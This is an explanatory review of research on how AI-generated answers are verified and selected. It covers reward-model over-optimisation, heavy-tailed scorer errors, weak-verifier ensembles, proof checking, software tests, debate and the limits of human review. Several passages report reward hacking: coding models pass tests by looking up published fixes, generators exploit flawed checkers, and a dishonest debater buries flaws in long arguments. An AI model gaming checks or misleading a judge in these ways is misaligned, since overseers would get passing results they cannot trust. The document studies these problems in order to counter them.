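Gao and colleagues think the fall happened because selection picked out kinds of answers that were rare in the scorer's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the scorer would prefer longer answers in general. Moderate selection would favour answers with more useful detail, but heavy selection would favour answers that were far too long. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

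Bigger scorers and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size were barely better than chance. A larger generator didn't make over-optimisation worse, but the researchers tried only two sizes. The most important limitation is that the experiment used a reward model's preferences as the truth. A scorer trained on a model's preferences may fail in different ways from one trained on human preferences.

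### Errors with heavy tails

Selection can lose all of its gain even when the scorer's errors are unrelated to quality, if extremely large errors are common enough. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of one exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Wealth and earthquake damage have heavy tails, while heights and most measurement errors have light ones.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a score as the sum of true quality and an independent error, and studies the average quality of the candidates that score above a threshold as the threshold rises. If the error has light enough tails, as a bell curve does, this average rises without limit, provided that quality itself has no limit. If the error has heavy tails and quality has much lighter ones, the average eventually falls back to that of a random sample.

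Suppose quality follows a bell curve, and the error is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³ (an invented example).

| Score above | Share of samples | Average quality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 36 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1 in 940 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 1 in a million | 0.03 |

Quality alone would essentially never produce a score of 100, so almost every such score comes from a huge error. Huge errors are as likely on average candidates as on good ones, so the candidates that pass are nearly average. A scoring program with a rare bug could produce errors like this. It would score nearly every candidate correctly but give an enormous score to the few that triggered the bug, and a long search would find them.

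Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models for heavy tails by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and by searching for texts with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which is somewhat reassuring. But the theorem behind that reassurance also requires the error to be independent of quality, which the researchers think is probably false in practice. This matters because the true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiment even though nothing there pointed to heavy tails.

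### How many comparisons a scorer needs

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how the gain depends on the amount of training data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the best achievable gain with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K grows roughly as √min(log M, K).

The M part holds because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. Suppose the qualities of all possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve, and the scorer knows only the results of those comparisons. It then knows nothing about any other answers, so the best it can do is find the best of the 2M, which is at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average. A gain of four standard deviations therefore takes at least about 1,500 comparisons, a gain of five takes 134,000, and a gain of six takes 33 million.

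The rule also implies that n in best-of-n should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, since a smaller n leaves some of what the scorer has learned unused and a larger n risks over-optimisation.

In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied 600 to 300,000 comparisons to scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and recorded the highest true reward. This reward followed √log M closely, and much better than M or √M. For the smallest scorer, log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact form of the rule is uncertain.

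The assumption that comparisons reveal nothing about other answers is too pessimistic, since real scorers generalise. These scorers judged answers to questions they had never seen, yet the gain still grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. The researchers have not yet tested the rule with human preferences. If it holds for them, a scorer trained on human judgements is a weak tool for going far beyond the answers people have judged, because each further step takes vastly more human work.

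### Combining weak verifiers

The results so far come from one scorer, or from several judges with equal votes. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) use "generation-verification gap" to mean the difference between coverage and the success rate after selection. Their system, Weaver, combined 33 reward models and judges, each with at most 72 billion parameters, and got much better results by giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

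Weaver estimates each verifier's reliability mostly without an answer key, by counting how often the verifiers agree. Suppose verifiers A, B and C judge 90%, 80% and 60% of answers correctly and make independent mistakes. A and B then agree 74% of the time, A and C 58%, and B and C 56%. If the verifiers are better than chance, only accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% produce those three agreement rates, so we can calculate the accuracies without knowing which answers are correct. Weaver uses a more general version of this calculation, along with known answers to about 1% of the questions.

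A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets, one on mathematics and three on science and general knowledge.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Unweighted average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Weaver achieved about four fifths of the gain a perfect verifier would have, and a majority vote achieved about one sixth. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, scored 86.7% with a single answer.

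This is good evidence that a group of poor verifiers can contain much more information than a simple average uses. But the calculation assumes the verifiers make mistakes independently, and the gains shrank as the researchers added verifiers, because the verifiers shared biases on hard examples. Weaver also had trouble on a set of olympiad-style problems where few of the answers were correct. Three of the four question sets are multiple choice, which makes selection easier because the verifiers only have to tell a few answers apart.

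Iyengar got mixed results from picking the answer with the highest published Weaver score. On the mathematics problems, this method was 86% to 93% accurate, compared with about 81% when judges selected the answer. On GPQA it was only about 43% accurate, less accurate than a single judge's verdict. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72% on a harder subset of GPQA, with a slightly newer generator. Neither paper explains the difference, so it is unclear how dependable the method is on hard science questions.

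### Checking the same answer many times

A single model can also become a better checker by spending more computation on each answer. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem and check each one 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looked for errors and gave a verdict. A solution's score was its share of favourable verdicts. If the top solutions had nearly equal scores, the model compared them in pairs, looking for where they diverged.

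On 15 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, a single attempt at each problem solved one, a majority vote of the 200 solutions solved four, and this method solved eight. For 11 of the problems, at least one of the 200 solutions had the right answer.

On one problem, only one of 200 solutions reached the correct answer, 601. A majority vote would have submitted 1, the answer that 124 solutions gave. The model's own checks scored each of those 124 solutions at 36% or lower and the correct one at 98%. So a model's own checks can sometimes pick out a correct answer that the model produces only 0.5% of the time. A verifier that accepts 1% of wrong solutions (f = 1%) would have accepted about two of the other 199.

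On some earlier AIME problems, the researchers turned the same checks into pass/fail verdicts, which accepted 7% of wrong solutions and rejected 7% of correct ones. At those rates, if one solution in 200 were correct, the precision ceiling would be only 6%. Picking the highest-scoring solution can do far better because, as Iyengar also proves, the ceiling is then the share of correct answers among the very highest scores. This works only if correct answers dominate the highest scores, and they don't when errors are heavy-tailed.

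The evidence is thin, because the experiment covered only 15 problems and was run once, and the striking case is a single problem. The method also did slightly worse than a majority vote on another set of olympiad questions, whose unusual format didn't suit it.

Checking took about 130 million tokens per problem, or about $650, while generating the 200 solutions took at most 1.6 million. Checking therefore used at least about 80 times as many tokens as solving, although the researchers could cut the cost to $12 by discarding weak candidates early and using a smaller model as the checker. The model recognised the answer more reliably than it found it, but only after a great deal of checking.

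### Training against a flawed checker

A checker's mistakes have different effects when developers use it to train the generator, because training changes p and so can move the precision ceiling. As in the earlier example with questions A and B, each round of ideal training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by τ/f.

Suppose again that p = 1%, τ = 90% and f = 1%. If the checker makes its mistakes at random, any wrong answer has a 1% chance of passing each time it is checked. If its mistakes are consistent, the same 1% of wrong answers pass every time.

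| Rounds of training | Correct answers if wrong ones pass at random | Correct answers if the same wrong ones always pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 48% | 48% |
| 2 | 99% | 45% |
| 3 | almost 100% | 42% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 26% |

Selection stops at 48% in both cases. Training exceeds 48% if the checker's mistakes are random, because a wrong answer that passes once will probably fail the next time. Checking each answer twice would have the same effect without any training. If the same wrong answers always pass, they gradually replace the correct ones, because the checker sometimes rejects those.

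The danger is greatest on problems the model almost never solves. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a million attempts but gives a wrong answer that passes the checker once in 10,000. Someone who selects from 100 samples finds no passing answer about 99% of the time and a wrong one about 1% of the time. A developer who draws 100,000 samples for training gets about ten that pass, probably all wrong. Training on them teaches the model to give that kind of answer, and it may start doing so on problems it could have solved. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on feedback from imperfect verifiers may learn to exploit the verifiers' weaknesses.

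Mistakes in selection are also easier to undo than mistakes in training. If developers find a flaw in the checker after using it only for selection, they can fix it and choose again from the same candidates. If they trained the generator with the flawed checker, the flaw has shaped the generator, so they may have to go back to an earlier version of the model. Any error rates measured before training also no longer describe the model's answers.

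Gao and colleagues compared using a scorer to train the generator through reinforcement learning with using it in best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of several answers. Reinforcement learning moved the generator much further from its original distribution for the same gain, and at first it needed a larger rise in the scorer's score to reach the same true reward. But its true reward peaked at a higher level. The researchers say their models were too weak to manipulate the scorer deliberately, and they advise caution in extrapolating to models that could.

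A common safeguard is to penalise the model during training for moving far from its original distribution, as measured by KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had the same effect on true reward as stopping training early. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely if the checker's errors have heavy tails. A model can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence, by very rarely giving an answer that is scored far too high while its usual answers stay the same. They suggest using scores with an upper limit or light tails.

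Developers can also collect new judgements during training, so that the scorer learns about the kinds of answers the model has started to give. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k stages, with a new scorer for each, raises the final true reward by βd log k, where β is the over-optimisation term for reinforcement learning. New judgements don't remove the loss from ordinary random noise in the scores, and any people who supply them must be able to judge the new answers.

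## Whether checking stays easier as tasks get harder

As tasks get harder, the generator's success rate p falls, and most of the answers a verifier accepts can end up being wrong even if its error rates stay the same. The success formula gives a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones a precision ceiling of 91% when p is 10%, 48% when p is 1% and 0.9% when p is 0.01%.

The ceiling stays steady only if the false-accept rate falls about as fast as p. With p at 0.01%, a ceiling of 90% requires a verifier that accepts no more than one in 100,000 wrong answers. Showing that a verifier is that reliable would require testing it on about 300,000 wrong answers and finding that it accepts none.

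Checking each answer several times could achieve this if the verifier's mistakes were independent. The table shows the ceiling when an answer has to pass every check.

| Success rate p | One check | Two checks | Three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 48% | 98.8% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 45% | 98.6% |

Only about one answer in 100 passes the first check and needs a second, so the extra checks add little work per sample. If real verifiers behaved like this, checking would stay easier than solving however hard the task. But real verifiers may repeat their mistakes when they recheck an answer, and wrong answers to harder tasks may be harder to reject. How much either happens depends on the kind of task.

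### Formal proofs and their statements

The work of checking a formal proof depends on the proof's length, not on how hard it was to find. Proof checkers also make errors so rarely that they can pick out correct proofs even when p, the chance that a single attempt is correct, is tiny. But people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim they meant to prove.

The work of checking a statement doesn't have to grow with the length of its proof. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, but the statement takes only a few, once the library has defined the zeta function. People also check the statement only once per problem, however many attempts the model makes.

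A small slip in a formal statement can make a proof or disproof of it worthless, though. Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so if someone leaves out the word "positive", 0³ + 1³ = 1³ disproves the formal statement. Suppose people formalise 1,000 open problems and make an exploitable slip in 2% of them, while the model can really solve 1%. The model then reports about 30 successes, two thirds of which are worthless. Further attempts don't help, because the slip is still in the statement.

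Statements are hardest to check when they need many definitions, as in the dispute over OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, another post on the same Columbia University blog, points out that the official description of the prize problem excludes existence proofs by compactness unless they also establish certain properties of the result. A compactness argument shows that a sequence of approximations has some limit, but not which one. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … has some terms that settle on 0 and others that settle on 1. If the post is right, Lean checked a true theorem weaker than the advertised one.

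Formal proof also moves work to the generator. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues wrote in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (May 2026) that formalising research mathematics can take experts months or years, even with AI's help, because the formal libraries are far from complete. That may be out of date, since OpenAI had Lean proofs for about 42% of its main results in October.

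### Informal proofs

Checking a proof written in ordinary mathematical language requires reading it, and current models are not good at this. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs for problems from university courses, textbooks, doctoral qualifying exams and a student contest. Experts with PhD-level training judged whether each proof was valid and located the errors. The researchers then asked other models to judge each proof. The last two columns of the table apply the ceiling formula to the measured rates.

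| Checker | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Ceiling at p = 50% | Ceiling at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 73% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 51.0% | 65% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 61% | 15% |

At p = 1%, even GPT-5.5's ceiling would be about 3%. These figures are too pessimistic for ordinary proofs, because the researchers excluded proofs that were easy to judge. But someone trying to solve hard problems will probably encounter many plausible proofs like the ones the researchers kept.

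Repeating the check helped much less than it would have if the verifier's mistakes were independent. Kong and colleagues trained their own verifier and ran it eight times on each of 94 proofs, accepting a proof only if all eight runs did. A single run accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and 23.0% of invalid ones. If the runs had erred independently, all eight would have accepted 19% of valid proofs and 0.0008% of invalid ones. The actual figures were 79.4% and 15.0%, so the verifier mostly made the same mistakes each time.

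The same paper has some evidence that models' checking declines more slowly than their solving as problems get harder. Models' scores for writing proofs fell by an average of 17 points from the undergraduate problems to the doctoral ones. On 91 proofs of 31 doctoral-level problems, ten of the 11 models rejected a larger share of the invalid proofs, for the right reasons, than in the whole collection. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose proofs at every level for being hard to judge, which could hide a real difference between levels.

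A model that writes good proofs is not necessarily a good checker. On the doctoral problems, models that wrote better proofs rejected more invalid ones (a rank correlation of 0.78), but they were hardly better checkers overall (0.21). GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission, as a serious error. It also accepted 25 proofs with structural errors, such as an incomplete argument, although only two of its own 94 incorrect proofs had errors of that kind.

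How well a model checks proofs also depends on its prompts. The open model gpt-oss-120b accepted 61% of the invalid proofs in Kong and colleagues' collection. But in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), a search for better prompts produced 12 that together led the same model to detect 137 of 140 reasoning errors. The proofs were different, which may explain part of the contrast. Using many prompts also raises the number of false alarms. If each prompt wrongly flagged 5% of sound proofs, independently of the others, 46% of sound proofs would be flagged at least once.

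False alarms are the bigger problem in some settings. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 flagged errors in all 247 correct proofs it checked, and GPT-5.2 did so in 12% of them. Extra samples don't help if the checker rejects every correct proof.

### Software tests

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team at Alibaba, argues that for coding agents (models that read, run and edit code over many steps), checking has become harder than generating. The main reason it gives is that every test only approximates what the user wanted, and users often can't fully describe what they want until they see a program that gets it wrong.

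The team built training tasks from real code changes on GitHub, separating each fix from its tests. The tests had to fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. Some tests still checked behaviour that the written request didn't mention, and some required the program to reproduce a typo. Faulty tasks were much more common among those that a model never solved. This complicates any measurement at low p, because some problems look hard only because the checker is wrong.

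Models also learned to pass the tests by looking up the published fix. The team trained one version of a model with a monitor that penalised such shortcuts and another without the monitor, then compared the two versions on three collections of software issues.

| Average over the three collections | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
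| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |

Anyone who looked only at the tests would have chosen the model that cheated more. The table probably undercounts the shortcuts, because the monitor that counted them was also used in training.

In programming contests, writing a full test, with the right output for each input, is often as hard as solving the problem, according to *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method needs only inputs. It runs all the candidate programs on each input, gives a vote to every program in the largest group that produces the same output, and submits the program with the most votes.

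Random inputs rarely reveal subtle bugs, so the researchers trained a model to study two candidate programs, experiment with them, and find an input for which their outputs differ. The table shows the share solved from one set of contest problems when Alibaba's Qwen3-235B wrote the candidates.

| Method of choosing | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a candidate at random | 92.1% | 48.6% | 9.9% |
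| Tests with model-written outputs | 86.8% | 53.4% | 25.6% |
| Voting on random inputs | 99.4% | 71.9% | 24.7% |
| Voting on the trained model's inputs | 99.9% | 80.3% | 44.0% |

Checking therefore added more on hard problems than on easy ones, although easy problems left little room for improvement. With a smaller generator, random inputs did slightly better than the trained model's inputs on medium problems (82.7% against 80.0%). The breakdown by difficulty may cover only some of the problems, because the paper reports an overall gain of 6.0 points for the smaller generator on this set, less than its gain at any single difficulty level.

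Voting has a more basic weakness as a way to surpass people. It works when correct programs agree with each other and wrong ones fail in different ways. If only one program in 64 is correct, it usually agrees with no other program, and any two that share a bug can outvote it. Better inputs can show that the programs differ, but not which one is right.

### Experiments and long plans

A laboratory measurement is just as accurate when the hypothesis was hard to think of. Suppose an experiment detects 80% of real effects and reports an effect for 5% of false hypotheses, and one hypothesis in 100 is true. Then 14% of the hypotheses that pass the experiment are true. Among those that also pass a second independent experiment, 72% are true, and after a third, 98%. Separate experiments can come closer to independence than eight readings by the same model, unless they share a fault such as a contaminated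 sample.

Time and money limit experiments. If each takes a month and a laboratory can run ten at once, testing 300 hypotheses takes two and a half years, while a computer can check 300 hexagon packings in a moment. More ambitious claims often take longer to test. A trial can show within weeks that a drug lowers blood pressure, but showing that it prevents heart attacks takes years.

Long plans are harder to check, because people can usually carry out only one. A city can't try 100 transport plans for ten years each from the same starting point, so it never learns how the other 99 would have turned out. People have to judge the plans by simulation or opinion, and how good the AI can get depends on how good those judgments are.

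Large software projects have a milder version of this problem. The Qwen team had an agent check the finished code for such projects against the specification over several rounds. Training on the projects it rated highly worked better than training on a random selection of the same size. Beating a random selection is a weak test, and the team calls building a faithful verifier for such tasks an open problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, concludes that verifying an agent's behaviour is often a bigger obstacle in training than capability, partly because useful feedback is rare during long tasks.

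### Taste and judgement

In fiction, where quality is a matter of taste, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small models can pick out better stories than they usually write. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters each wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared every pair and chose the story that won most often. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen story with other stories. The chosen story did better than a single attempt even when the model had only two to choose from, and the advantage grew with the number of stories and was greater for the larger model.

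Training on such judgements soon led to over-optimisation. When the researchers scored stories against a fixed rubric, a checklist of qualities a good story should have, the scores kept rising but the stories stopped improving after a few hundred training steps.

Their alternative uses a frozen copy of the original model as the judge, which compares pairs of stories on one criterion at a time. A new criterion is added every 100 steps. The newest counts for half of the reward, and the earlier ones share the rest equally. By the time the model learns to exploit one criterion, the reward has shifted toward a newer one.

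With this method the model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. On one writing benchmark it beat the original model 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% after training on a fixed rubric. On another benchmark the two methods scored almost the same, 80.9 and 80.3, against 77.0 for the original. People preferred the new model's writing to the original's 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence that a small model can improve using its own judgments of writing, but the comparison was with a 4-billion-parameter model, not with good writers.

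A judge can also be good at ranking models but poor at choosing between two pieces of work. The Qwen team had models score websites against checklists averaging 26 items. Their rankings of eight models were close to people's (rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91), but they agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of 15,698 comparisons between websites. The comparisons probably allowed ties, since a coin toss between two options would agree half the time. Errors average out when ranking models over 671 tasks, but not when picking the best of n websites for a single task.

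Some disagreement about the right output may be permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) divides uncertainty about the right output into a part that more information could remove and a part that depends on the reader. If half of all readers want a happy ending and half want a sad one, no model can learn which is correct. This limits how well a model can match one particular answer, but a model could still write a story that most readers prefer to the existing ones.

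### Splitting the work into parts

People who expect checking to stay easier usually hope to divide hard checks into easy ones. If one reader can't hold a 50-page proof in mind, different readers could each check a page, or models could point out possible flaws for people to confirm. The second approach builds on Christiano's reply to Wentworth that confirming a flaw is usually much easier than finding it.

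Barkallah and colleagues tried the first idea on mathematics. A model rewrites a proof as a set of modules in ordinary language, each with its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument between them. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that any results the module relies on are correct. Another step turns the reports from these checks into a verdict, so that trivial complaints don't lead to the rejection of a sound proof. The researchers prove that if the modules stay short, the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of modules, while the text needed for each check doesn't grow.

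In one proof of an olympiad problem, an early result showed that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition and not the second. The error is easy to miss in a long proof, but the checker caught it once the rewritten version put the two claims side by side.

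The researchers compared this method with having a model read the whole proof, on three collections:

- **200 contest proofs:** With eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps, and splitting raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof.
- **100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected:** With eight runs of the same model, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the errors, though splitting found more of them.
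- **16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors:** One run of GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with splitting and 54% without it, or about 16 errors against 13. More runs raised the first figure to 71% and barely changed the second.

The fall from 90% to about 60% is the clearest sign in these experiments that checking gets harder as the mathematics does. Some of the fall may have other causes, because the papers were longer and their authors had already missed the errors. Splitting improved the results modestly, and the last collection is very small.

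*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports better results from a system that checks research-level proofs one step at a time. The system found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs and passed eight of 11 valid ones, while GPT-5.4 repeatedly accepted invalid proofs when it read them whole. The system rejected one of the other three valid proofs because it took a condition literally where the expert had relied on an unstated convention. Ten invalid proofs is a small sample, and a system that misses a quarter of flaws in the long run could still catch all ten.

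Even when splitting works well, it may not be enough at very low p. Suppose a checker catches 90% of false modules and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. A correct proof with ten modules passes 90% of the time, and a proof with one false module passes 9% of the time. With 100 modules, those pass rates fall to 37% and 3.7%. Correct proofs are about ten times as likely to pass at either length, so length no longer makes the verdict less informative. But this ratio stays the same as proofs get longer, and it would have to keep rising to hold the ceiling as p falls.

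### Flaws between the parts

Parts that are each correct can still fail when combined. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program supplied thrust data in pound-force seconds and another read it as newton-seconds. A reviewer who checked either program by itself could have found nothing wrong.

Something similar happens in proofs. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that one false claim can leave the rest of a proof locally valid, with no visible sign of the error. If the proof is split into modules that are checked separately, every later module takes the false claim as given and passes, so the error can be caught only in the module that makes the claim. In Kong and colleagues' study, 88% of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted contained faulty reasoning or structural errors, and the researchers suggest that finding these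 requires examining the whole argument.

Splitting a proof can also hide a flaw, because the model may leave it out or quietly repair it while rewriting. Barkallah and colleagues found that their method did worse without the step that compares the rewritten proof with the original. It also did worse when the model judged each original step alone, so the gain comes largely from stating what each part assumes.

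### Disputes that the judge can't follow

Pointing out a flaw works best when the critic can supply decisive evidence. Ma and colleagues give an example from a contest problem about removing pairs of numbers from a list. Two programs had passed all the official tests, but the trained model found a list of seven numbers for which one returned 159 and the other 167. A person can work out the answer for such a short list by hand. The program that returned 167 ignored a rule about which numbers are next to each other.

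Arguments are harder to settle. In AI safety via debate, two models defend opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges picked the right one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help. But the debaters could quote the story, and software checked the quotations against it, so a judge could often settle a point by reading one line.

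Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a harder case in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can make an argument with so many steps that the honest debater can't find the flaw, despite knowing the argument is wrong. The honest debater can then say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, which anyone could also say about a long correct argument.

When a mathematician writing in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about OpenAI's October manuscripts, the model's answer described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". If experts can't follow a paper, they also can't easily tell whether a model's criticism of it is right.

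### When people can't keep up

If people do the checking, their time limits how many samples are worth drawing. A mathematician with 1,000 hours who needs ten hours per proof can check 100 proofs. If each proof has a 1% chance of being correct, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 is correct. If each has a 0.01% chance, that falls to 1%. Generating a million proofs wouldn't help unless something else discarded most of them first.

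OpenAI's October release is the best evidence that mathematics has reached this point. The 722 manuscripts took about three hours of model time each, or about 90 days in total. International Business Times Australia notes that experts typically need months or years to review a major result. If 58% of the manuscripts lack a Lean proof and an expert needs one month to review each of those, the reviews would take one person about 35 years.

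Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that researchers expect validation to take years, and that some readers found results others had already proved and explanations that made no sense. Reviewers may also refuse to check the work. According to Infobae, the Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop collaborating with OpenAI.

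Formal proof removes much of this limit when people only want to know whether a theorem is true, as the certification of the Riemann hypothesis within a day shows. It may also help them understand a proof. According to the Columbia blog post, other groups began using AI agents to write their own accounts of the Yang–Mills argument within hours of the Lean code's release. People would still have to check those accounts, because Lean checks only the code.

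There is less evidence for software. The Qwen team writes that expert review is faithful and hard to fool but "cannot scale", though the team doesn't measure how long reviewers take. Tests scale better, but *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes running them as an important bottleneck in training coding agents.

The Qwen team also tried using the people who requested the work as verifiers. It collected 535,737 exchanges between professional software engineers and a coding assistant, and had a model infer from each reply whether the engineer was satisfied. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the replies were negative, 3.5% were positive and 76.6% were neutral. When the assistant had done well, engineers usually moved on to the next request, so even users who read the work rarely say clearly that it is right.
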